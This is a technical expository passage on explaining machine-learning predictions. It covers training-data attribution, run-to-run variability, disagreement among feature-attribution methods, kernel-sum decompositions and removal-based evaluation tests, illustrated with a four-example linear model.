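The four-example model ends training with the same weights whatever its starting weights. Asking why it gave (0, 1) the label +1 is therefore much the same as asking why training on these four examples leads to that label. For most networks these are separate questions, because two training runs on the same data, with different starting parameters or a different order of examples, usually produce different models that may disagree about some inputs. Sufficient feature sets, attributions and circuits describe one trained model. Li and colleagues' definition of influence averages over the randomness in training, so it describes what the procedure tends to produce.

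### One removal, many outcomes

Even in the four-example model, the two questions have different answers once A and D are removed. Gradient descent then moves from its starting weights to the nearest pair of weights that fits B and C. If it starts at (a, b), the final score of (0, 1) is −0.2 + 0.4a + 0.8b.

| Starting weights | Final weights, all four examples | Final weights, B and C only | Label of (0, 1), B and C only |
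|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | +1 |
| (0, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Suppose each starting weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Without A and D, the score of (0, 1) then has mean −0.2 and variance (0.4² + 0.8²) × 0.25 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. About 67% of runs give the label −1 and the rest give +1.

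Whether the label +1 depended on A and D therefore varies from run to run. Every run on all four examples produces exactly the same model, so nobody could tell from the final weights which answer is right. An explanation in terms of training examples has to be about either the training procedure or one training run, and explaining one run requires more information than the finished model provides.

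### Influence on the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as a random draw from a distribution of models that depends on the dataset. They define the distributional influence of an example k as

Δ(distribution of the output with k, distribution of the output without k)

where Δ is some measure of how two distributions differ. It could be the difference in means, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the joint removal of A and D, these are 1.2, 0.2 and about 1.28.

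Methods that average over runs usually report only the difference in means, which can miss a large effect. Suppose we replace A and D with two examples that have the same features, (1, 2), but opposite targets, +1 and −1. The best score for (1, 2) is then 0. Together with B and C, this fixes the weights at (0.4, −0.2), so (0, 1) scores −0.2 in every run.

Removing the contradictory pair leaves the average score of (0, 1) at −0.2 but raises the standard deviation across runs from 0 to 0.45, and a third of the runs now give it the label +1. The average stays the same because the starting weights average zero, so (1, 2) scores 0 on average even without the pair.

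Mlodozeniec and colleagues found similar cases in trained networks. In a regression with one feature, removing one training example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs. On handwritten digits, they predicted that removing certain examples would make the output vary less between runs while hardly changing its average, and retraining confirmed this. This could help someone choose which examples to leave out to get a model that behaves more consistently each time it is retrained.

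### Influence functions without a single minimum

The usual derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the same formula from the training run itself. Let r be the rate at which the parameters respond as example k loses weight. Differentiating one step of gradient descent with step size η gives, on average over the random batches,

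new r = r − ηHr + η∇ℓₖ

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and ∇ℓₖ the gradient of the example's own loss. If r settles down, the last two terms must cancel. Then Hr = ∇ℓₖ, so r = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ, which is the influence function. This doesn't require the loss to be convex, and each run can settle in its own minimum with its own value of r. To approximate the distribution without example k, one can therefore take models from several runs and shift each by its own influence function.

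The theorem requires the step size to shrink at a suitable rate and the run to end at a local minimum, since r grows without limit at a saddle point. The example's gradient must also have no component in directions where the loss is flat. Even then, r may have a component in those directions that depends on the history of the run, and the influence function omits that component. In a test on concrete-strength data, the omitted component was tiny, and the influence function's predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the whole run.

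Shifting each model in this way would still miss the effect of the contradictory pair, because the gradients of the two examples cancel and the predicted shift is zero in every run. That prediction is correct for a slight change in the pair's weight, since any positive weight still fixes the model at (0.4, −0.2), but the runs can differ only if the pair is removed completely.

### When one example's effect is lost in the noise

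Removing one example from a large training set usually has a small effect compared with the differences between training runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this for small convolutional networks. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large an effect if the training image had none. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, the p-value averaged 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the batches did. With 150 images of handwritten digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025. They advise trusting attributions only for the rare pairs where the effect is consistent across runs.

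Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret such results more favourably. Researchers had concluded that influence functions fail to predict leave-one-out retraining, but if training is noisy, even a perfect account of the distribution of outcomes would correlate poorly with the result of a single retraining. Detecting the effect of one example may take many runs, which is rarely an option for language models because it is prohibitively expensive, as Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Prototype Language Models*.

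Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, include the noise in their definition of influence. They consider a test that uses only the output of a training run to determine whether the dataset included a certain example. The easier this is, the more influential the example. The test can wrongly indicate that the example was missing or wrongly indicate that it was present. They call the trade-off between the rates of these two errors the example's f-influence.

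A single number may not be enough to describe the effect of removing a training example. In one illustration, removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 percentage point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but removing the first is better for someone who will retrain once, and removing the second is better for someone who will train many times and keep the best model.

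Panda and colleagues nevertheless reduce influence to a single number. They argue that because training consists of many similar steps, the trade-off approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with the same spread, and that the distance μ between their means can then serve as the example's influence. Examples can be ranked by μ, but it can't represent the contradictory pair, whose removal changes only the spread.

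Evidence that existing scores depend on chance comes from training a network twice on the same handwritten digits, with only the positions of the first two examples of one class swapped. One of these examples had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all selected rather different examples when the order of the data changed, while the new method was more consistent. This dependence on order is a serious fault if the scores are meant to guide a decision about future training. It is less clearly a fault if they are meant to describe a particular run, because an example may really have had more effect in the run where it came first.

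### Attribution within one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, defend the single-run question. When someone asks how a training example affected a particular model, they argue, an average over other models that might have existed doesn't answer it. They divide the error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output

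A better method can reduce only the first part. If we remove A and D without knowing the starting weights, the best prediction for the score of (0, 1) is −0.2, and the second part is 0.2. If we fix the starting weights and the order of the data, the output depends only on the dataset, so the second part is zero.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training example, for one such fixed run. It works backwards through the run, computing at each step how the final output depends on the current parameters, and from this how much each example in the batch contributed through that step. Summing an example's contributions over all steps gives the derivative for that example. TracIn also adds up contributions step by step, but it ignores how a change at one step would have changed later steps. This is why it gave A a contribution of 0.75 in the four-example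 model, where the exact derivative tends to 0 as training continues.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random selections of 1% of the training data and retraining with the same random choices. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. Part of the gap may arise because the tests measured predictions for one run, while earlier methods were at best meant to predict the average over runs. But averaging an accurate single-run method's results over several runs also gives an answer about the training procedure, whereas an answer about one run can't be recovered from an average.

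Even an exact derivative only approximates the effect of removing training examples. All four derivatives are zero in the fully trained four-example model, so MAGIC would predict no change in the score from removing A and D, but removing them lowers it by 1.2 in the run from (0, 0). In the experiments, the predictions also became less accurate as the share of removed data grew.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that slight changes in the weights of the examples must change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines aren't smooth. One remedy is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method doesn't measure the effect of the data in those steps.

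Each prediction requires its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total computation when there are many predictions to explain. The derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can measure the influences on a weighted combination of many predictions. The method makes a limited number of passes, chooses combinations that capture as much as possible, and estimates the influences on each prediction from the results.

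Reducing the computation makes the estimates much less accurate. For 500 test images and 1% of the training data removed, estimates from all 500 passes had a correlation of 0.91 with the results of actual retraining. The best method with fewer passes reached 0.45 with 100 passes and 0.34 with 50. On a small language model, the corresponding figures were 0.995, 0.55 and 0.39. The estimates from fewer passes beat alternatives that used the same amount of computation, but they fell far short of the near-perfect predictions that make the single-run approach attractive.

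### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Random starting weights can also change which feature matters more in an explanation, even when the label and score stay the same. When models are trained on B and C alone, every run fits both examples exactly and gives B, the input (2, −1), a score of 1. With a baseline of zero, the shares of x₁ and x₂ in that score are 2w₁ and −w₂. They are 0.8 and 0.2 in the run that starts at (0, 0), but 0 and 1 in the run that starts at (0, −1). Over all starting weights, x₂ gets the larger share in about a quarter of runs.

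In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues distinguish models that give an input different labels from models that give it the same label but appear to rely on different features (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026). They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying only the starting parameters, only the order of the data, or only the random choice of units that dropout switches off during training. They then took the networks in each pool with close to the best accuracy and, whenever two of them gave an input the same label, compared the two networks' highest-ranked features.

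On the tabular datasets, networks generally agreed least about which features were important when their starting parameters varied. On images, the source of randomness mattered less. Varying the starting parameters often produced fewer near-best networks than varying the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more about labels, so the number of near-best networks didn't reliably indicate how much they disagreed. Apicella and colleagues point out that different attributions don't prove that two networks work differently inside.

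*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the data, but it doesn't make the explanation wrong about the model it describes.

### The claim that stable rankings are impossible

A preprint by three independent researchers claims to prove that the problem has no complete solution. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, by which they mean correlated with one another. They define the terms as follows:

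- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model the procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The proof assumes that two of the possible models rank some pair of features, j and k, in opposite orders. To be faithful to both models, a stable ranking would have to put j above k and k above j. This is a contradiction as long as a ranking can't put two features above each other, a condition the preprint states only in a footnote.

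The argument is valid, but it doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness and stability, as defined, already conflict, so the preprint's claim that one can have any two of the three properties is mistaken. Its proposed solution is to average attributions over at least 25 models and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. But a tie isn't faithful under the preprint's definition of faithfulness, since each model ranks one feature above the other. The three-way trade-off holds only if that definition is weakened. If a faithful ranking only has to avoid reversing the model's order, ties are allowed, and only a complete ranking has to contradict one of the two models.

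The preprint claims that, for standard training methods, any correlation between features is enough for models with opposite feature rankings to exist. Its proof relies on each feature being equally likely to rank higher. That follows if the features are interchangeable, including in how they relate to the target, but correlated features aren't necessarily interchangeable. The proof also needs exact ties between attributions to have probability zero, and the preprint acknowledges that its argument for this is informal.

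In B and C, x₁ is always −2 times x₂, so the features are perfectly correlated, yet x₂ ranks above x₁ in only a quarter of runs. If we measure x₁ in units twice as large, the features become interchangeable apart from their sign, and the proportion rises to half. With all four examples, the correlation is still −0.71, but every run gives the same weights, so no ranking changes. The preprint does exempt procedures that always produce the same model.

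Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems with proof-checking software, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions hold for real data. Their survey of 77 public datasets is better evidence about real data. It found unstable rankings in 68% of them, so reversals seem common even if correlation doesn't make them inevitable. Their theorems concern a ranking meant to describe many models at once, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what attributions can reveal about a single model.

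### Which purposes call for which reading

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses two correlated features, income and the ratio of debt to income. They argue that if retraining can change which feature ranks first, the reason in a refusal letter is a coin flip. But the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. If that model relied mainly on income, a letter citing income is correct, and a letter based on an average over 25 models might not be. Someone who wants to contest a decision or repair a deployed model needs an explanation of the specific model involved.

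A scientist who uses a model to look for the genes behind a disease needs an explanation that holds for the training procedure, not just for one trained model. A gene that ranks first in one run and far down in the next may have ranked first because of the starting parameters. A high rank across runs is better evidence that a gene matters, but the gene can still be unrelated to the disease if the model uses it as a suppressor.

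When an explanation cites training examples, the choice between explaining one trained model and explaining the training procedure depends largely on whether anyone will train the model again. An engineer who plans to delete suspect examples and retrain needs to know about the procedure, because the next run will usually involve new random choices. So does a company that wants to pay contributors according to how useful their data will be in future models. A photographer who asks whether her pictures affected a particular output is asking about a run that has already happened, and the developer can answer her only if it kept a record of the starting parameters and the order of the data.

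Some complaints involve both the trained model and the training procedure. Suppose a third of training runs would have produced a model that approved an applicant whom the deployed model refused. The deployed model's features can correctly explain the refusal, but the applicant may still object that it depended on chance, and only the distribution of decisions across runs can show that. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) think such disagreement undermines trust when the stakes are high. They propose to reduce it by correcting outliers in the data, fixing biases in the region around an input, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree there.

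## Whether the answers conflict or can be joined

There are now many different answers to why the four-example model gave (0, 1) the label +1. The table lists the main ones and the question each answers.

| Question about (0, 1) | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which feature values guarantee the label? | x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 together |
| Which features could change the label if only they changed? | x₁ alone, or x₂ alone |
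| Why +1, when D got −1? | x₂ |
| Why +1, when C got −1? | x₁ |
| How much does each feature move the score from that of (0, 0)? | x₁ by 0, x₂ by 1 |
| How much does learning each feature move the expected score, on average over both orders? | x₁ by 0.5, x₂ by 0.5 |
| How does each feature vary with the score across the dataset? | x₁ by 1, x₂ by 0 |
| Which single training example would change the score if removed? | none |
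| Which smallest set of examples would flip the label if removed? | A and D |
| How much did each example add to the score during training? | A and D 0.75 each, B and C −0.25 each |
| What does the model compute? | the sum of the features, then its sign |
| What could a refused applicant with this input change? | debt, from 0 to −2 |

All twelve answers are true of the same model, so they can't contradict one another. "x₂ moves the score by 1" and "x₂ doesn't vary with the score across the dataset" seem incompatible only if both are read as measures of x₂'s importance.

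The table doesn't show which row a doctor or an engineer needs. Two people who ask the same question can also get different answers because one of them estimated the quantity badly. When two explanations of a real network differ, it is often hard to tell whether they answer different questions or one of them is wrong.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. The data scientists considered two methods to disagree if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite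 signs.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, was 0.90 when the features were large patches of the image. It was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, when the features were single pixels.

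In a follow-up study, data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model makes the true explanation harder for any method to find, so different methods produce different false ones. This may be partly right, but the methods also disagreed about logistic regressions, whose weights anyone can read. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a simpler reason: the methods usually compute different quantities. If so, a difference between Integrated Gradients and SHAP isn't evidence against either. But if one method ranked the features differently each time it ran with the same baseline and number of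 samples, that would be evidence of a fault. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore first check that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

Recent work has looked for the sources of disagreement one at a time:

- *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which uses radar images of floods, keeps to methods that cover up parts of the image. Their attributions shift with the way the parts are covered.
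- *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. It includes a constructed case in which a feature enters the model linearly, with no interactions, and its attributions still differ because it depends on other features. The same thing happened to x₁ and x₂ in the marginal and conditional rows of the earlier table.
- *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models that make the same predictions, and finds that the attributions differ, much as Apicella and colleagues found for networks from different training runs.

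*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains networks so that the methods agree about them, which lets a developer set the amount of disagreement. But agreement is weak evidence of correctness. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* points out that explanations that agree closely can all be wrong. They can also agree by accident. At the input (1, 1), the gradient of the four-example model and the shares with a baseline of zero are both (1, 1) only because both features equal 1.

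### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input. The methods differ in which inputs they count as around it (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error of the fit (the loss). Some fit the linear model to the network's scores and others to the slopes of those scores.

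| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus normally distributed noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | the input plus normally distributed noise | scores |
| Gradient × Input | the input shrunk very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | the input shrunk by any factor from 1 to 0 | slopes |
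| Occlusion | versions that single out one feature at a time | scores |
| LIME | versions with some features switched off, weighted by closeness to the input | scores |
| KernelSHAP | versions with some features switched off, weighted by Shapley's formula | scores |

This predicts much of the pattern that Krishna and colleagues had found on tabular data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed with either method in the other. The table lists the first pair as adding noise to the input and the second as shrinking it. The pattern was less clear on text, where the gradient-based methods generally resembled one another more than they resembled LIME or KernelSHAP.

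Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least the distance between the network and the closest linear model. Looking for the best explanation is therefore futile without specifying a neighbourhood. For example, the function from an earlier section that rises to 1 and then levels off has a slope of 0 near x = 2 but an average slope of ½ from 0 to 2, and no straight line can have both slopes.

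Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model itself whenever the model is linear. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because for a linear model one linear explanation is right everywhere. But methods still disagree about linear models. In the four-example model, the gradient is (1, 1), which recovers the model, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0, 1) at our input, which doesn't. By this criterion, the gradient is the better method. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the score responds to changes, but the gradient is the wrong method for the customer who asks what made up her extra 300, because she wants that amount divided into shares.

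### Does a shared technique give a shared definition?

Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of unification to all three types of attribution. In their grid of methods, many techniques appear under every type. SHAP applies the Shapley formula to features, Data Shapley applies it to training examples, and Neuron Shapley applies it to the units of a network. LIME fits a linear formula over features, datamodels fit one over training examples, and COAR fits one over network components. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, and TracIn does the same along the path the network's parameters take during training.

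The grid helps researchers, who can borrow an approximation from a neighbouring column or notice an empty cell, but the columns still answer different questions. The Shapley formula needs a value for every subset, and each column has a different way of getting it. Leaving out a feature means substituting another number for it. Leaving out a training example means training a different model, and leaving out a component means interfering with the trained model halfway through its computation. For (0, 1), the formula gives 0 and 1 for the two features with a baseline of zero, and 0.55, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.55 for the four examples. Both lists add up to the score of 1, but the formula doesn't determine how much of A's 0.55 belongs to x₂.

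### One sum over examples and features

To connect the lists, we have to look at how the score comes about. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the prediction as a function of the input and the training data, with the parameters as an intermediate step. We can therefore trace the prediction back to either one, and in a linear model to both at once.

In the four-example model, the loss is at its minimum when both parts of its gradient are zero. If we solve those two equations with the targets left as unknowns, each example turns out to contribute separately to the weights. An example with features (a, b) and target y adds

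- y(a + b)/4 to w₁
- y(a + 2b)/4 to w₂

This gives (0.25, 0.5) for A, (0.25, 0) for B, (0.25, 0) for C and (0.25, 0.5) for D, which add up to the trained weights (1, 1). The score of any input is then an exact sum with one term for each pair of a training example and an input feature. For (0, 1), the x₁ terms are all 0 because x₁ is 0, and the x₂ terms are 0.5 for A, 0 for B, 0 for C and 0.5 for D. Summing by feature gives the feature shares, 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Summing by example credits A and D with 0.5 each. The score therefore came from x₂, and the model learned its weight on x₂ from A and D.

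There is another way to divide the same sum, because each training example has features too. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, ask which parts of which training examples are responsible for a prediction. They start with a linear model whose training examples all lie on the x₁ axis except for one, which lies on the x₂ axis. For an input on the x₂ axis, all the credit goes to that one example, and within it to its x₂. The result is tidy because the two features never vary together in those data. In the four-example model they do, and the two ways of dividing the score come apart:

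| Example | Through the input's x₁ | Through the input's x₂ | From the example's own x₁ | From the example's own x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can divide the score of (0, 1) among the features of the input, which credits all of it to x₂, or among the features of the training examples, which credits all of it to x₁, because x₂ is unrelated to the target in the training data and its contributions there cancel. These two divisions of the same sum correspond to the two sides of the dispute about suppressors. The score is computed from x₂, but x₂ has its weight because of how x₁ relates to the target and to x₂. The arithmetic gives no reason to treat one division as the explanation and the other as a by-product.

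B and C each have a total of 0, which makes them look irrelevant, but only because 0.5 and −0.5 cancel out.

Bacha and George don't have such a sum for deep networks. They measure how closely the gradient of the loss on a training image aligns with the gradient of the loss on the test image, then find which pixels of the training image affect this alignment most. In one demonstration, a training photograph showed a person and a dog. The region with the person mattered most for a test picture labelled "person", and the region with the dog mattered most for one labelled "dog". Ordinary data attribution would have returned the whole photograph both times.

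### Sums over training examples in deep networks

Representer theorems give an exact sum over training examples for the last layer of a deep network, if that layer is trained to its minimum with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. At the minimum, the gradients of the penalty and the training loss cancel, so the weights are a sum of each example's activations from the layer below, multiplied by the slope of its loss. The score of a new input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Yeh and co-workers proposed using this sum to explain predictions in 2018.

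*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights depend only on the examples at or inside the margin between the classes. This makes the sum much shorter. The paper also combines the method with feature attribution to show which features of the input and of each influential example account for the match. Both methods explain a network with a new last layer and treat the earlier layers as fixed. An example that helped the network learn to detect fur therefore gets no credit if it lies far from the margin.

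Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, includes every layer. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts by adding up the similarities between a new input and the training examples, each with its own weight. The argument takes three steps:

1. During a very short stretch of training, the score of an input x changes by the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters, multiplied by the change in the parameters.
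2. Gradient descent changes the parameters by a sum over training examples. Each example contributes the gradient of its own score, multiplied by minus the slope of its loss.
3. The change in the score of x is therefore also a sum over examples. Each term is minus the slope of the example's loss, multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up these changes over the whole of training, and adding the score that x had at the start, gives the final score.

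Domingos calls the accumulated dot product the path kernel. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same changes to the parameters changed both their scores. The theorem requires a differentiable model and steps small enough for the parameters to follow a smooth curve, and it allows training on random batches. The derivation works as well for the activation of a unit halfway through the network as for the final score, so in principle one can trace part of a circuit to the training data in the same way.

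Real training takes steps of finite size. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found that this makes the earlier approximations considerably inaccurate, and derived an exact version. Within each step, the gradients of the training examples stay fixed because gradient descent calculates them only at the start. The gradient of the new input varies, so the method averages it along the straight line between the old and new parameters. On small networks, the result matched the network's output to machine precision. The theorem assumes that the untrained network gives every input the same output, which Bell and colleagues ensure by starting the last layer at zero. In general, it yields a separate kernel machine for each training step. These merge into one if the slope of each example's loss stays constant during training, which is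 true of the usual classification loss if the network's output is taken to be the logarithm of the class probabilities.

Domingos thinks his theorem makes networks much easier to interpret and casts doubt on the idea that they discover new representations. This seems too strong. In an ordinary kernel machine, the similarity measure is fixed and each training example has the same weight for every new input. In his theorem, the weights depend on the input, as he acknowledges, and the path kernel depends on the entire course of training. The network may store its examples, but it has had to learn what makes two of them similar, and the theorem's sum over examples doesn't explain that learning.

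### Exact sums are not unique

For the four-example model, the path kernel is the ordinary dot product of the features. It gives A and D 0.75 each and B and C −0.25 each, the same figures as TracIn. These figures and the sum in the previous table are both exact, although the sum gave A and D 0.5 each and B and C 0 each.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, tried to settle the form of such sums with axioms, as others had done for features. One axiom is that an example with no effect on its own prediction should have none on any other. They prove that an explanation satisfies their axioms exactly when each training example's contribution is a weight that doesn't depend on the new input, multiplied by a kernel that compares the example with that input. A further axiom requires the contributions to add up to the score. An explanation can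 meet it exactly only if the model is a weighted sum of the kernel's values at the training examples, and otherwise only approximately.

Both sums for (0, 1) have the required form, but they use different kernels, and the axioms don't determine which to use. Even with the kernel fixed, the answer may not be unique, because different weights can give the same model. A and D have opposite features, so raising both their weights by the same amount doesn't change any prediction. With the dot product as the kernel, raising them until D gets 0 and A gets 1.5 keeps the sum exact. Tsai and colleagues recognise this problem and choose the weights that reflect how sensitive the loss is to each example's prediction. As the regularisation in their method approaches zero, that choice again gives 0.75 and −0.25.

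### Why an exact sum need not predict a removal

The trajectory figures didn't predict the effect of removing A, because D makes up for its absence. The same is true of the first sum, since retraining without A changes the other terms in both:

| Sum | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sum, all examples | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First sum, without A | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
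| Path kernel, all examples | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Path kernel, without A | – | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1 |

Deleting the terms for both A and D is just as misleading. It leaves 0 in the first sum and −0.5 in the second, whereas retraining from zero gives −0.2.

A sum predicts the effect of changing one part only if the other parts stay the same. The first sum meets this condition when a target changes, because the targets appear in it only as multipliers. Reversing A's target turns its 0.5 into −0.5 and the score into 0, which matches the earlier result for relabelling. In the path-kernel sum, changing a target also changes other parts of the sum. In a deep network even the kernel would change, because different targets lead the parameters along a different path.

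Domingos offers no test of what happens when one removes an example, and his theorem doesn't promise anything about it.

### Networks built so that the sum holds

Making the network predict with a particular sum can also avoid the question of which sum is right. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) removes the usual last step of a network, which turns scores into class probabilities. The network instead places each input at a point in a low-dimensional space and gives each training example a weight that falls quickly with its distance from the input. The probability of a class is the share of the total weight that belongs to training examples of that class.

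The new model was nearly as accurate as a conventional network of the same size. It came within about 0.3 percentage points on eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, and was 1.4 points worse on the ninth. Training took roughly 50% longer per pass through the data. The complete explanation involves every training example, but a few are often enough to reproduce the model's label. The ten nearest examples alone gave the same label as the full model 98% of the time on photographs of clothing, and 85% of the time on programming questions with 20 possible topics.

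Here the network actually computes its output with the sum, so there is no need for a surrogate or a choice among kernels. Deleting an example from the sum at prediction time also has exactly the expected effect. But the example helped to train the part of the network that places the inputs, and deleting its term doesn't undo that. Card and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to explain why the model gives the training examples the weights it does. If the model calls a picture a shirt because the picture is close to certain shirts, explaining that closeness again involves features or internal computation.

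### Training examples that shape an explanation

The two kinds of answer can also be joined in the other order, by asking which training examples are responsible for an explanation. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) consider someone who receives a surprising explanation, such as advice to make an impractical change to get a loan, and wants to know where it came from. They define influence much as Li and colleagues do, taking the explanation as the behaviour that the training examples influence.

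Training examples can affect the explanation of a prediction without affecting the prediction itself. In the four-example model, example B has a score of 1. If we remove A and D and retrain from zero, B's score is still 1, but its feature shares, with a baseline of zero, change from 2 and −1 to 0.8 and 0.2. As a result, x₂ would seem to support the label instead of opposing it.

Artelt and Hammer found something similar in small networks trained on data about diabetes patients and loan applicants. They studied the average cost of recourse, meaning how much people with an unfavourable label would have to change to get a favourable one. Their algorithm goes through the training examples in random order and records how much each update changes this average. Calculating a counterfactual after every update would take too long, so the algorithm uses the gap between the two classes' scores instead.

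They then removed between 1% and 30% of the examples that had raised the cost most, and retrained. The average cost fell in almost all cases. Removing the examples that Data Shapley ranked as most important for accuracy often raised the average cost, and reduced accuracy more. They also looked for examples that widened the gap in worst-case cost between men and women in the loan data. Removing these narrowed the gap about as much as Data Shapley did, or more, and again reduced accuracy less.

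The algorithm scores examples one at a time and offers no guarantee about removing several together. In the four-example model, removing A or D alone doesn't change B's explanation, but removing both does.

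## How to tell whether an explanation is correct

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a real network, so researchers either look for a consequence that a correct explanation should have or build an artificial case where they know the answer. Artelt and Hammer took the first approach, testing their rankings of training examples by removing the top ones and retraining. When researchers compare explanation methods, their choice of test can favour one definition of explanation over another.

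### Removing the features called important

Pixel flipping replaces an image's pixels with a neutral value one at a time, starting with the pixels that have the highest attribution. If the attributions are right, the network's score for the label should fall quickly, but it may fall only because the altered images are so unlike the training data.

Removing pixels from an image can lower a network's accuracy simply because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. In 2019, Sara Hooker and co-workers proposed a test called remove-and-retrain to avoid this problem. It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on such images, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information.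 By this test, several popular methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Yao Rong and co-workers pointed out in 2022 that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, since a network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. To reduce this effect, they fill the holes with values estimated from the surrounding pixels.

Both tests count a suppressor as important. In the noise problem from the section on suppressors, x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is pure noise that helps to cancel the noise in x₁. With the same numbers as before, the accuracies work out as follows:

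| Feature removed | Replace with its average, same model | Shuffle its values among examples, same model | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| x₂ | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| x₁ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

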